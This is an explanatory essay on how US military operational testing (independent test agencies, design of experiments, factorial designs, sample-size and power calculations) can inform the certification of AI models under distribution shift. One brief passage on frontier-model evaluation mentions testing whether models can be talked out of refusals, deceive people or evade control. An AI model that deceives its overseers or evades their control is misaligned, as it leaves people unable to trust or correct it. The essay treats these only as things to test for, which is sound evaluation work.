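# Lessons from military operational testing for certifying AI under changing conditions

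## Operational testing and the problem of changed conditions

Operational testing is the trial of a military system by the people who will use it, in conditions close to those they will meet in the field. Armed forces run such tests because a result from one set of conditions may not carry over to another. Suppose a camera system finds nearly every vehicle on a dry test range in June. That result is direct evidence about dry ranges in June. Testers need good reason to think the differences do not matter before they can use it to predict whether the system will also work in snow, at night, or against a crew that has parked under netting.

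People who evaluate AI models have the same difficulty. They test a model on one set of tasks and inputs, and the public then uses it on others. The US Department of Defense (DoD, renamed the Department of War in September 2025) has dealt with the military version for more than fifty years and has developed rules about who may run a test, on what equipment, with which users, and who may judge the result.

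### Developmental and operational tests

A new weapon goes through two main kinds of testing before troops receive it in quantity. The first, developmental testing, is part of the engineering work and is usually described as checking whether the system meets its specification. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes it somewhat more broadly, as testing that contractors and government testers do before production and fielding to learn how sound the design is and what the system could do in combat.

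Operational testing asks whether the intended users can do their job with the system. In federal law, section 139 of Title 10, reproduced in GovInfo's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, defines an operational test as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for use in combat "by typical military users". The manufacturer's engineers are not typical users, because they know how to work around the system's flaws. Under section 4171 of the same title, which appears in PolicyRisk's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*, an assessment based only on computer modelling, simulation or program documents does not meet the requirement for an initial operational test.

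A test is not operational just because soldiers are at the controls. DoD (2023) guidance on the human side of testing quotes an earlier instruction that developmental tests should also have actual operators work through whole missions, but in a controlled environment. These tests are meant to collect data on how people and machine interact, and to find problems before operational testing. The controlled environment helps engineers trace a fault to its cause, but it also removes much of the weather, confusion and enemy action that the system will later face.

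The equipment matters as much as the setting, because a hand-tuned prototype could pass a test and leave the buyer knowing little about the systems that will come off the production line. DoD's current rules, in *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), require an initial operational test to use production systems or articles that represent them. For hardware, this means the manufacturer assembles the test articles with the parts, tools and processes intended for full production, and installs the intended production version of the software.

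### Effectiveness, suitability and survivability

Operational testers judge a system on three main properties defined by DoD. Operational effectiveness is the degree to which a unit equipped with the system can carry out its missions. Because the definition concerns the unit, an accurate sensor may still prove ineffective if nobody can read its display under pressure. Operational suitability is the degree to which the military can deploy the system and keep it working, including its reliability, maintenance, safety, transport, training and supply of people and parts. Survivability is the degree to which the system and its users can survive an attack, such as a missile strike or a software intrusion, and resume the mission. Testers also judge weapons on lethality, the ability to destroy or disable the target. Government testers gather much of the evidence on survivability and lethality in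 separate live-fire tests, in which they attack the system or fire it at realistic targets.

A system can have one of these properties and lack the others. A reconnaissance drone that finds what its operators are looking for on every flight is effective. But if it needs a new motor every ten hours, it is probably unsuitable, and if a cheap jammer brings it down, it is not survivable. A single score for "performance" would not show which of these properties the drone lacks.

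### Who tests, who oversees and who decides

The army, the navy and the air force each have a test agency that plans and runs operational tests. The arrangement dates to the early 1970s, when, according to the National Academies, the deputy secretary of defense directed the services to designate field commands for this work that were independent of both developers and eventual users and reported directly to the chief of staff. The need for independence from users is less obvious than the need for independence from developers, but a command that has waited years for a new aircraft may badly want it to pass. GAO found in June 2025 that major programs were expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability.

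Under section 4171, the manufacturer's employees may not help conduct the operational test of a major program, except in roles that the department plans for them to fill in combat, such as maintenance. A contractor that helped develop the system also may not help set the criteria for collecting data or evaluating performance.

Congress established the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, called the testing office below) in 1983. It oversees the agencies but does not run the tests itself. For programs on its oversight list, the office must approve the overall test strategy and the plan for each operational test before the test can begin. It must also approve later changes to the plan. If the testers lose data that the plan required, the test remains incomplete unless the office waives the requirement.

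When DOT&E decides whether to approve a test plan, it can address conditions that the test would otherwise miss. It approved 87 test plans in fiscal year 2025, according to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), and commonly attached caveats to the documents it approved. One frequent caveat concerned thin coverage of the operational environment, including arctic and tropical settings.

After the test, the agency and the testing office analyse the data separately. The Director then gives an opinion on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the items tested are effective and suitable for combat. Keeping these judgements apart is wise because a system can do well in a test that left out the hard cases, and a reader who saw only the good result would not know they were missing. The office published 28 such evaluations in fiscal 2025. It describes its purpose as showing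 where in the operational envelope (the full range of conditions in which a system is meant to be used) a weapon performs well and where it is deficient.

An acquisition official called the milestone decision authority, not the Director, decides whether to buy or field the system. For a major program, section 4171 forbids a final decision to go beyond low-rate initial production until the secretary of defense and the defense committees of Congress have received the Director's report. But the section does not oblige the department to stop if the Director finds the weapon ineffective. The department may even put a system into operational use before that final decision, in which case the Director must report as soon as practicable.

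This division of roles no longer applies to every program. In December 2025 Congress ordered an alternative pathway for new software programs and others that the secretary designates (section 218 of that year's defense act, reproduced by PolicyRisk). Programs on the pathway are exempt from the initial operational test. The testing office keeps full access to their raw data and evaluates it independently, but may not demand a particular test plan or require its advance approval. The office's oversight list also fell from 265 programs to 173 in a year, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Terrill's *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that the office has taken its public reports off its website.

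### What "certifying" can mean

The testing office therefore evaluates weapons and reports on them, but does not certify them as fit to field. DoD uses "certification" for narrower approvals, such as those for airworthiness, nuclear safety or interoperability, which other authorities grant. The Joint Interoperability Test Command, for example, certifies systems that exchange data with organisations outside their own part of the department.

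An authority can certify an AI system by accepting, on the basis of an independent report, that a named version performs well enough for a stated purpose, with stated users and under stated conditions. No test could support a guarantee that the system will work wherever anybody uses it, so the certificate applies only while the system and its use stay within those terms.

Military test agencies carry out follow-on operational testing when a fielded system has been modified, when its performance has degraded, or when it faces a new environment, mission or threat. DoD also tells program managers to agree with testers in advance on what will trigger a new evaluation. Triggers can include the passage of time or a substantial change in the operational environment. The rule is sensible, but it depends on somebody noticing that the environment has changed.

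### Distribution shift and its kinds

Machine-learning researchers call changed conditions distribution shift, meaning a difference between the data developers used to build or test a model and the data the model receives in use. The definitions here follow *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a survey of methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Let *x* stand for an input, such as a photograph, and *y* for its correct label, such as "pedestrian". Then *p(x)* describes how often each kind of input occurs, *p(y)* how often each label is correct, and *p(y|x)* how likely a label is to be correct for a given input.

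In a **covariate shift**, *p(x)* changes while *p(y|x)* stays the same. The survey's example is a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The images are darker, but what counts as a pedestrian hasn't changed. Suppose a detector misses 2% of pedestrians by day and 20% by night. If nine-tenths of the test cases come from daytime, the overall miss rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. In a car that does half its driving after dark, the same detector's miss rate is 11%. A tester could have predicted this increase from separate day and night results, but not from the 3.8% alone.

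In a **label shift**, the frequency of each label, *p(y)*, changes, but what cases with a given label look like, *p(x|y)*, stays the same. Influenza, for example, causes much the same symptoms in January as in July, but far fewer clinic patients have it in July. Suppose a symptom checker flags 90% of patients with influenza and wrongly flags 10% of those without it. If 30% of patients have influenza, about four in five flags are correct, but if only 2% have it, fewer than one in six are. A tester who knows the two error rates can again calculate how often flags will be correct in a new season, provided someone can estimate how common the illness has become.

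In a **concept shift**, *p(x)* stays the same while *p(y|x)* changes, so the inputs look the same as before but the right answer is different. For example, suppose a company uses a program to check expense claims and lowers its limit for a dinner from $80 to $50. The same receipts keep arriving, but a $60 dinner now breaks the rules, and the program goes on approving it. The tester needs new answers, because the old ones are out of date and no recalculation from the old test results alone will help.

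Real changes are usually mixed. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a hospital robot that moves from working with staff to working with patients, which changes both what it encounters and what its observations mean. The causes can also be mundane, such as a blurred lens or a software module that reports a temperature in Celsius to another that expects Fahrenheit.

It also matters whether a failure occurs inside or outside the conditions the developer has promised to cover, which engineers of autonomous vehicles call the operational design domain. Hodge and colleagues use the example of a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. A Chinese sign falls outside its domain, so no safety claim ever applied to it. A rare European sign that appeared in only a few training images falls inside, so the claim applies even though the model may never have learned the sign. Failure on the European sign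 is more troubling for a certifier because the certificate would seem to cover it. Somebody has to test inside the domain, in uncommon conditions as well as common ones, because careful wording of its limits cannot prevent such a failure.

### The evaluation of frontier models

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, undergo several kinds of tests before and after release. Capability tests measure what a model can do, such as solving mathematical problems or finding exploitable flaws in software. Safety tests examine whether it refuses dangerous requests, whether users can talk it out of refusing, and whether it deceives people or evades their control. Reliability tests check whether it gets the same task right repeatedly, including when the wording changes. Developers do much of this testing themselves. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute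 and outside organisations such as METR and Apollo Research also test models, usually with access that the developer has agreed to give. Testing continues after release because developers update their models and customers connect them to new tools, give them new instructions and use them for tasks that nobody tried beforehand.

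## Choosing the conditions to test

A test agency cannot fly a drone in every kind of weather over every kind of ground, so it has to choose which conditions to test. DoD's testers do this with design of experiments, a method in which they vary several conditions according to a plan so that they can work out how much each one affected the result. Statisticians developed the method for farming and industry, and military testers were slow to adopt it. A National Research Council panel reviewed the test plans for several weapons, including the Longbow Apache helicopter, and found no evidence of a methodical approach to planning (*Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition*, 1998).

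In October 2010 J. Michael Gilmore, then director of the testing office, told the test agencies what he would look for before approving a plan. His two-page memorandum, DOT&E's *Guidance on the use of Design of Experiments (DOE)* (2010), lists five elements:

- a goal, which should reflect how well a unit can carry out a whole mission in a realistic environment;
- numerical measures of effectiveness and suitability that relate to the mission;
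- the factors that affect those measures, and a plan that covers their levels broadly while concentrating on the factors of most interest;
- a method for varying the factors across both developmental and operational testing;
- statistical power and confidence, where they make sense, so that decision-makers can weigh the cost of more testing against the risk of a wrong conclusion.

Gilmore asked for substance instead of a "cookbook", because every program needs its own compromises. Later guidance still reflects the list. DoD's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024) cancelled the office's older guidebook but still requires planners to describe response variables (the results they will measure), factors, levels and sample sizes. DoD's (2025) guidance on developmental tests of autonomous systems also includes "scientific test and analysis techniques", the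 department's name for the wider family of methods.

### From the mission to the factors

Suppose an army is buying a small drone with an optical vehicle recogniser, software that marks vehicles in the camera picture and names their type. A reconnaissance platoon will use it to find enemy vehicles and report them before they move. The test planners ask how well the platoon can do this across the conditions in which the drone will fly. Asking only whether the software labels 90% of pictures correctly would leave out the operator, who has to notice the label, believe it and send the report.

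Next the planners need a measure, and the official requirements may not supply a good one. In *Report on the Test Science Roadmap*, Warner (2013), then the testing office's science adviser, describes a ground combat vehicle whose key requirements could have been met by a passenger van: it had to seat nine passengers, fit in a C-130 transport aircraft and carry a particular radio. In such cases testers pressed for measures closer to the mission, such as the outcome of mock battles. These measures can expose problems that a test of the equipment alone would miss. One analysis of an Apache helicopter test found that having the pilots also control an unmanned aircraft could hinder the mission.

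For the drone, a reasonable measure is the number of seconds between a vehicle entering the camera's view and the operator correctly reporting it. A time contains more information than a hit or a miss, so testers can learn as much from fewer flights. When the operator never reports a vehicle, analysts can still use the result by recording it as "longer than the time allowed" and applying statistical methods made for such incomplete measurements.

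Gilmore wanted operators and engineers to choose the factors together from the start. An operator may know that crews like to park along tree lines, and an engineer may know that the camera performs poorly in glare. Together they will name more factors than testers have the resources to vary. DOT&E's planning template, *Design of Experiments*, lists four ways to handle a factor. Testers can vary it systematically, hold it constant, record whatever value it takes, or demonstrate it in a few separate runs because it is dangerous, expensive or rare. They can also run small screening tests during development to find which factors make little difference.

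Say the planners settle on four factors with two levels each:

| Factor | Level − | Level + |
|---|---|---|
| A: viewing angle | steep | shallow |
| B: background | open field | tree line |
| C: season | dry | snow |
| D: vehicle configuration | bare | under netting |

The levels tested should span the full range of conditions in which the system will operate, even where the written requirement does not. Warner complains that requirements often cover only a narrow part of that range, so a test based on them alone may leave out the difficult conditions.

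Planners also have to consider how performance changes between the levels they test. The National Research Council panel gives the example of a missile whose chance of hitting is close to 1 at short distances, falls quickly as the distance grows, and then levels off near zero. Testing at two distances on the flat part of that curve would suggest that distance hardly matters. The panel advises testing more where performance varies most, which requires some earlier data on where that is.

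### The full factorial design

A full factorial design tests every combination of levels. Four factors with two levels each give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations, or cells. The last column of the table is the product of the four signs in each row, counting − as −1 and + as +1.

| Cell | A: angle | B: background | C: season | D: configuration | ABCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − steep | − field | − dry | − bare | **+** |
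| 2 | + shallow | − field | − dry | − bare | − |
| 3 | − steep | + trees | − dry | − bare | − |
| 4 | + shallow | + trees | − dry | − bare | **+** |
| 5 | − steep | − field | + snow | − bare | − |
| 6 | + shallow | − field | + snow | − bare | **+** |
| 7 | − steep | + trees | + snow | − bare | **+** |
| 8 | + shallow | + trees | + snow | − bare | − |
| 9 | − steep | − field | − dry | + netted | − |
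| 10 | + shallow | − field | − dry | + netted | **+** |
| 11 | − steep | + trees | − dry | + netted | **+** |
| 12 | + shallow | + trees | − dry | + netted | − |
| 13 | − steep | − field | + snow | + netted | **+** |
| 14 | + shallow | − field | + snow | + netted | − |
| 15 | − steep | + trees | + snow | + netted | − |
| 16 | + shallow | + trees | + snow | + netted | **+** |

Analysts estimate the **main effect** of season by subtracting the average time in the eight dry cells from the average time in the eight snow cells. Both groups contain the same mix of angles, backgrounds and configurations, so those factors cancel out.

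Two factors have an **interaction** when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. Suppose netting delays the operator's report by 5 seconds on dry ground but by 25 seconds in snow, because snow settles on the net and hides the vehicle's outline. The size of the interaction is usually defined as half the difference between these delays, which here is 10 seconds. To calculate it, analysts multiply the signs in columns C and D, then take the difference between the average time in the cells where the product is + and the average where it is −.

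Analysts can estimate 16 quantities from the 16 cells: the overall average, four main effects, six interactions between two factors, four among three factors, and one among all four.

Testers can run a full factorial, which covers every combination of conditions, when runs are inexpensive. The testing office's worked example, DOT&E's *Design of Experiments (for a Precision Guided Weapon)*, combines four kinds of terrain with two target orientations, two levels of contrast and two ranges of sun elevation. An aircraft can fly each of the 32 combinations three times because it carries the weapon past the target without releasing it. Live shots cost more. Warner describes a plan for an air-to-ground missile with 1,080 potential targeting conditions. The planners used an "optimal" design, in which software picks test points by a mathematical criterion, and reduced the test to 68 shots.

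### Testing half the cells

If the army can pay for only eight of the drone's cells, the standard choice is the eight with a plus in the last column (cells 1, 4, 6, 7, 10, 11, 13 and 16). Each level of each factor then appears four times, and each combination of levels of any two factors appears twice. The first eight cells in the table would be a poor choice because none of them has a netted vehicle. Statisticians describe the standard half fraction by its **defining relation**, I = ABCD, where I stands for a column of plus signs.

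Because of the missing cells, analysts can't separate some interactions. If A × B × C × D is +1 in every tested cell, then A × B always equals C × D. (Multiplying both sides by C × D shows this, because C² and D² are both 1.) The column of signs for the angle-background interaction is therefore identical to the one for season and configuration. These interactions are **aliases**, and analysts can estimate only their sum. *Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) shows the same pattern in an eight-run experiment on product stability, where AB is mixed with CD, AC with BD, and AD with BC. The eight runs yield estimates of an average, four main effects and three of these sums.

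In the example of snow-covered netting, suppose that no other interaction exists. In the half fraction, the average time in cells 1, 4, 13 and 16 will be 10 seconds longer than in the other four, apart from chance variation. The analysts cannot tell whether this is because netting is worse in snow or because a shallow angle is worse against trees. In the first case, the platoon should distrust the drone in winter, and in the second, it should fly the drone higher near woods.

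Aliasing can also hide a problem completely. If the angle-background interaction were −10 seconds and the season-configuration interaction +10, they would cancel out. The analysts would see no sign of either, and the platoon would not discover the problem with the netting until its first winter.

Testers can separate AB from CD by flying the other eight cells, where ABCD is always −1 and the same comparison gives AB − CD. If the first half gives AB + CD = 10 and the second gives AB − CD = −10, then AB is 0 and CD is 10. A good reason to test in stages is that testers can see whether the first half produces a puzzling result before paying for the second.

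Some half fractions are worse than this one. Maghsoodloo, in teaching notes from Auburn University, explains that planners should choose ABCD over a three-letter relation such as ABC because it gives the design a higher **resolution**, the number of letters in the shortest term of the defining relation. Gilmore set out what this means for operational tests in a second memorandum, DOT&E's *Best Practices for Assessing the Statistical Adequacy of Experimental Designs* (2013):

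| Resolution | What analysts can separate |
|---|---|
| III | Main effects may be mixed with two-factor interactions |
| IV | Main effects are clear of two-factor interactions, but some of those interactions may be mixed with each other |
| V | All main effects and two-factor interactions are clear of each other |

With I = ABC, an apparent effect of viewing angle might really be an interaction between background and season. With I = ABCD, the main effect of angle is mixed only with the interaction among the other three factors, which planners usually assume is small.

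The resolution a test needs depends on the **order** of the statistical model analysts want to fit. A first-order model contains only main effects. A second-order model adds two-factor interactions and, for continuous factors, simple curves. A third-order model adds three-factor interactions and more complicated curves. Gilmore considered second-order models generally adequate for characterisation (estimating how performance varies across the envelope), because a few main effects and low-order interactions dominate most systems. This is a rule of thumb and may not hold for a particular system.

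By that standard, eight cells are too few for the drone. If the planners can run 16, a better choice than the full factorial may be to add time of day as a fifth factor, E, and run 16 of the 32 possible cells with I = ABCDE, a resolution V design. They would learn about night flying without running any more cells, as long as the interactions among three or more factors were small.

The National Research Council panel called the general problem "Dubin's challenge", after Henry Dubin, technical director of the army's operational test command, who asked how testers could use a few tests to learn about a larger number of scenarios. The panel concluded that they can do this only by assuming that the scenarios have something in common. It illustrated the effect of such assumptions with a hypothetical missile, fired once at each of four distances with obscurants such as smoke and once at each without.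 With no assumptions, the estimate for each scenario rests on one shot and has that shot's variance, σ². If smoke adds the same error at every distance, the variance falls to 0.625σ². If the error also grows linearly with distance, the variance falls to between 0.275σ² and 0.475σ², depending on the scenario. But if the assumptions are wrong, the estimates will be biased despite their lower variance.

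### One factor at a time, or only the hardest cases

Changing one factor at a time from a baseline, which would be many people's first idea, misses the interaction between snow and netting. For the drone, this means testing cell 1 (steep, field, dry, bare) and then cells 2, 3, 5 and 9, none of which contains a netted vehicle in snow. Suppose snow alone delays the report by 5 seconds, and netting alone also delays it by 5. A tester would add these and predict a delay of 10 seconds for a netted vehicle in snow, but with the interaction described above, the real delay is 30 seconds.

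Varying one factor at a time also wastes flights, because it estimates each effect from only two cells. In the half fraction, every flight contributes to the estimate of every main effect. To match the precision of the half fraction's eight flights, the one-at-a-time plan would need four flights in each of its five cells, or 20 in total. Warner reports that testers varied one factor at a time in the developmental testing of the SPY-1D naval radar and needed 2,880 test points. A later study found that a designed experiment could have cut the number of runs by a factor of ten. Part of the saving would have come from analysing all the conditions together, since the testers had repeated each set of conditions 10 to 20 times to judge it separately.

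Planners who are short of time may prefer to go straight to the hardest conditions, assuming that a drone that works there will work anywhere. The National Research Council panel thought it could be worthwhile to test a system beyond its requirements, for example at 25 tons when the required payload is 20, because future needs are hard to foresee.

Gilmore objected to plans made up only of the "most stressing cases". He wrote in 2013 that such a test may find problems, but its factors are confounded, meaning that their effects are mixed together. Testers therefore cannot say much about what caused a problem or about performance in other conditions. His memorandum gives the example of a test that uses large targets only at long range and small targets only at short range, so nobody can separate the effect of size from that of distance. Likewise, if the platoon does badly in cell 16, the cause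 may be the angle, the trees, the snow, the netting or some combination of them.

A good result in cell 16 would also be less reassuring than it seems, because the planners are only guessing that it is the hardest case. A green net on fresh snow may be easier to spot than a bare vehicle painted white. Both the full factorial and the half fraction include cell 16, so testers can try this case without giving up the comparisons that explain the result. Software testers use combinatorial designs to find faults caused by particular combinations of settings. Gilmore also judged these designs unsuitable for characterisation in most cases, because they have little power to detect differences in performance.

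A balanced design gives rare conditions a larger share of test flights than they would have in service. Half of the drone's cells are snowy, even if the army expects snow on only one day in ten. The plain average of the test results is a poor forecast of average performance in service, so analysts have to reweight the results by how common each condition is, as with the day and night results for the pedestrian detector. Planners who care mainly about typical performance might put more flights into common conditions, but they would learn less about the rest. Warner found that some agencies designed their tests carefully and then reported only a single average, which left out most of the information gained from the design.

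### Conditions that testers cannot set

The drone's testers can choose where to park a vehicle and whether to cover it, but they cannot control the snow. DOT&E's guidance on *Design of Experiments* notes that standard designs assume testers can put the runs in random order. Randomising helps prevent a gradual change, such as the crew's growing skill, from being mistaken for the effect of one of the factors. The testers cannot switch between dry and snowy ground from one flight to the next, so they would probably make one dry visit and one snowy visit. They would then need a split-plot design, in which one factor changes rarely and the others change often.

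The two visits provide only one comparison between seasons, no matter how many flights each contains. If the developer updated the software between visits, testers could mistake the update's effect for an effect of snow. They can still compare netted vehicles with bare ones in random order within each visit, then check whether the difference in results changes between visits. The Operational Test and Evaluation Force's *OT Statistical Test Design and Analysis Handbook* (2020), written for the US Navy's operational testers, warns them to expect less than a 50% chance of detecting the effect of a hard-to-change factor. It still tells them to include such factors, because they can study those factors' interactions properly.

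Testers cannot control other conditions, such as haze, wind and passing cloud, but they can record them. The National Research Council panel considered recording a condition crucial when it affects performance, because analysts who ignore it are likely to get substantially biased estimates. If most of the netted vehicles happened to appear on hazy days, analysts who ignored the haze would attribute its effect to the netting. If testers record visibility on each flight, analysts can try to adjust for it.

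Recording a condition helps only if it varies separately from the planned factors. In the testing office's guided-weapon example, humidity is one of the conditions to record, but in the planned runs it is high at every coastal and urban target and low at every mountain and desert target. If the weapon did worse on the coast than in the desert, even perfect records might not show whether terrain or humidity was responsible. The example also leaves camouflage and jamming out of the main design and covers them in 30 demonstration runs. All the runs with satellite-navigation jamming take place in the mountains, so they would show little about jamming over a city.

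When testers control too few of the important conditions, they have to rely on what DOT&E's *Scientific Test and Analysis Techniques* calls observational analysis, which looks for patterns in whatever conditions occurred and provides weaker evidence. Warner describes an analysis of several years of tests of the Excalibur artillery shell that identified possible causes of failure. Establishing the actual causes would have required a designed experiment or supporting engineering work. Even a well-designed test can end up relying on observational analysis, since Warner had also seen field conditions differ from those in the plan. If the snow melts halfway through the drone's winter visit, for example, the testers lose some of their planned combinations of conditions.

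### Beyond the tested conditions

Analysts often want to predict performance in conditions that nobody tested. Gilmore's 2013 memorandum distinguishes interpolation, which stays within the range of the data, from extrapolation, which goes outside it and is riskier. Predicting performance at an angle halfway between the drone's steep and shallow levels is interpolation. The prediction assumes that performance changes fairly evenly between those two levels, which testers can check only by adding flights at a middle angle.

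Season is harder because dry ground and snow are categories, with no scale between them. Spring mud and autumn leaves are separate conditions, and the drone's 16 cells don't include them, or rain, sand or city streets. Gilmore warned that design of experiments offers no "magical" way to predict performance in untested regions of the envelope. He wanted testers to validate any model used for operational testing with live data from the full range of operational conditions. If the army expects to use the drone in the Arctic, testers have to fly it there, because no statistical method can make up for the missing tests.

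## How many trials a test needs

After planners have chosen the conditions, the number of trials they need depends on what they want to learn. They can use a short formula if they only want evidence that a system succeeds often enough overall, but they need a different calculation to find out which conditions make it fail.

### Showing a minimum success rate

Suppose the army wants evidence that its platoons, using the drone, correctly report at least 95% of vehicles within the time allowed. Each flight has one vehicle to find. Let *R* be the success rate to be shown, here 95%, and *n* the number of flights. If the true rate is exactly *R*, the chance that every flight succeeds is *Rⁿ*. If the true rate is lower, the chance is smaller.

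The army also chooses a confidence, *C*. In this kind of test, confidence is one minus the accepted risk of passing a drone whose true rate is no better than *R*. The army therefore needs enough flights to bring *Rⁿ* down to 1 − *C*. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the **zero-failure rule**:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*), rounded up

For a 95% success rate at 95% confidence, this is ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = 58.4, so the drone needs 59 successes in 59 flights.

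| Success rate to be shown | Confidence | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 22 |
| 95% | 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 95% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 2,995 |

At 95% confidence, the number of consecutive successes needed is close to three divided by the tolerated failure rate, so cutting that rate to a tenth takes ten times as many trials. The confidence level describes the test procedure, not the probability that a particular drone is good enough. In a test for a success rate above 95%, a drone with a true success rate of 95% or lower would pass at most one time in 20.

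A buyer who is willing to accept one failure needs 93 flights instead of 59. In return, good drones pass more often. One with a true success rate of 99% has a 55% chance of getting through 59 flights without a failure, but a 76% chance of getting through 93 with no more than one. Small tests are especially hard on good systems. The National Research Council panel worked out that, to show 81% reliability at 80% confidence with eight trials, a system must succeed in all eight. Its true reliability has to be about 97% before it has even a 79% chance of doing so. (Testers draw these chances as an operating characteristic curve when they set the criteria for passing.)

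The testers have to decide before they start how many failures to allow. Suppose they plan 59 flights, see one failure, and then fly 34 more to try to pass under the one-failure rule. A drone with a true success rate of 95% then has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.5%. Testers can avoid this by using a sequential test, in which they set the rules for stopping or continuing beforehand and account for them in the calculation. The panel wanted wider use of sequential tests because on average they need fewer trials for the same confidence and power. But they are hard to arrange when testers have to book soldiers and test ranges for fixed dates.

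The zero-failure rule also assumes the trials are independent. The army learns much less from ten flights past the same parked truck on one afternoon than from ten flights past different trucks, and repeated runs of an AI agent on one task can have the same weakness.

Even if the flights are independent, 59 successes support a claim only about average reliability over the conditions tested. If six of the flights were over snow, the army has only six successes in snow. Solving the rule for reliability gives *R* = (1 − *C*)^(1/*n*), so at 95% confidence, six successes show only that the drone's reliability over snow is at least 0.05^(1/6), or about 61%. A drone that failed on 39% of its flights over snow would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding on all six.

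### Power for each factor

In June 2013 Gilmore complained to the navy's operational test command that nearly all its test designs chose the number of trials with a single hypothesis test, which compares the average result across all conditions with one required value. His memorandum, *Flawed Application of Design of Experiments (DOE) to Operational Test and Evaluation* (DOT&E, 2013), gives the extreme example of a system that always fails in one set of conditions and always succeeds in another. Its average success rate is 50%, which doesn't describe its performance in either set.

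A month later, in DOT&E's memorandum on best practices to all the test agencies, he also objected that a calculation based on the overall average uses the number of trials but ignores where they fall in the operational envelope. For the drone, 60 flights over a dry field in June would have the same calculated power as 60 flights spread over every season and background. Planners could therefore show a reviewer high calculated power for a very poor test. Laura Freeman, a statistician at the Institute for Defense Analyses, put this calculation under the heading "The wrong way to think about power" in a 2014 briefing on DOT&E's methods.

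Gilmore accepted that a single hypothesis test may be suitable if testers cannot vary any factors, or if the requirement is a true minimum, as with body armour. He thought such minimums were rare. For most weapons, somebody set the required value years earlier with one set of conditions in mind, and it would be more useful for commanders to know in which conditions the weapon works.

He asked planners to calculate power separately for each factor. To test the effect of netting, for example, analysts assume that it makes no difference, then check whether the results for bare and netted vehicles differ by more than chance would plausibly explain. They may report an effect that does not exist, and **confidence** here means one minus the accepted risk of this false alarm. They may also miss a real effect, and **power** is the probability of detecting a real effect of a stated size. The size must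 be stated because a test that would almost certainly reveal a fall from 90% to 50% could easily miss a fall from 90% to 85%.

Power depends on the confidence, the **effect size** (how large a difference the testers want to detect), the variation between trials, and the number of trials. If planners demand more confidence without adding trials, they lose power. The effect size should be a difference that would matter to the system's users. Some testers objected that nobody knows the variation before a test. Gilmore replied that planners can estimate it from older systems, simulation, engineering judgement and earlier phases of testing.

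By 2020 the navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force had adopted much of this. Its handbook sets a usual goal of 80% power at 80% confidence for each effect of interest, but allows large designs to miss it for some effects. The confidence level is rather low. If four factors all make no difference, testers have about a 59% chance of at least one false alarm at 80% confidence, compared with 34% at 90%. The handbook advises analysts to use a higher confidence level when a false alarm would have serious consequences.

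### Sizing the drone test

Suppose platoons succeed on 90% of flights against bare vehicles, and the army would want to know if netting reduced this to 75%. The planners want 80% power and accept a 10% risk of a false alarm, counting an apparent effect in either direction. A standard approximation for the number of flights at each level is:

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.25) / (0.90 − 0.75)² = 76.3, so 77

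The figures 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 10% false-alarm risk and the 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much pass/fail results vary at the two success rates. The last bracket contains the effect size, which the formula squares, so small effects take many more flights to detect. To detect a fall half as large, from 90% to 82.5%, the planners would need about 258 flights at each level.

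A test of netting alone would take 154 flights, and four separate tests of the drone's four factors would take 616. A balanced design needs far fewer flights because each one counts towards all four comparisons. Flying 20 times in each of the eight cells of the half fraction takes 160 flights and gives 80 at each level of every factor. The calculation is too optimistic for season, since the testers make only one visit in each season.

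The planners could also fly ten times in each of all 16 cells. They would still have 80 flights at each level and could separate the interactions that the half fraction mixes together. Eight cells are the better choice only if setting up a new combination of conditions costs a lot compared with flying in it again.

For the same reason, adding a factor need not make a test larger. Gilmore's June memorandum criticised a navy manual for teaching that it must. *Science of Test* (Lillard and Freeman, 2014) describes a plan for testing the F-35 fighter's attacks on ground targets, where planners had identified 128 possible combinations of conditions. By adding five trials to an earlier plan of 16, the planners could also find out whether the aircraft's variants and its two main weapons differed in performance, provided analysts fitted one statistical model to all the data.

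Removing a condition saves less than it seems to. If the army cuts snow and its 80 flights from the drone test, only 40 flights remain at each level of netting, and the power to detect the fall from 90% to 75% drops from about 80% to about 56%.

Sharing flights between factors leaves few in any one cell. If all 20 flights against netted vehicles in a snowy field, viewed from a steep angle, succeed, the zero-failure rule shows a success rate of at least 0.05^(1/20), or only about 86%, at 95% confidence. To show a 95% success rate separately in each of the eight cells, the drone would need 472 flights without a failure. Analysts can estimate the rate in one cell more precisely with a model that also uses data from the others, but the estimate then depends on the model's assumptions about how the factors interact.

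Budgets often limit tests to far fewer trials than the statistical calculation requires. For the Longbow Apache, planners wanted a 90% chance of detecting an increase in hit probability from the older helicopter's 50% to 60%, with a 10% false-alarm risk. According to the National Research Council, this took 325 chances to fire for each of the two helicopters. The panel added that when a program's budget cannot pay for the calculated number, officials negotiate, and the test usually ends up much smaller.

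The panel would have preferred planners to compare the cost of each additional trial with the expected losses from the mistakes it might prevent. The losses from buying a bad weapon and from sending a good one back for more work can be very different, and a standard 80% or 90% level doesn't account for that difference. The panel conceded that the comparison is difficult, partly because it may require weighing soldiers' lives against the cost of testing.

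### Measuring how well instead of whether

Replacing a pass/fail result with a measurement is often the most effective way to reduce the number of trials. If the time limit for a report is 60 seconds, pass/fail scoring counts reports after 3 and 59 seconds as equal successes, and reports after 61 seconds and ten minutes as equal failures. With the recorded times, testers can see performance getting worse before many flights exceed the limit.

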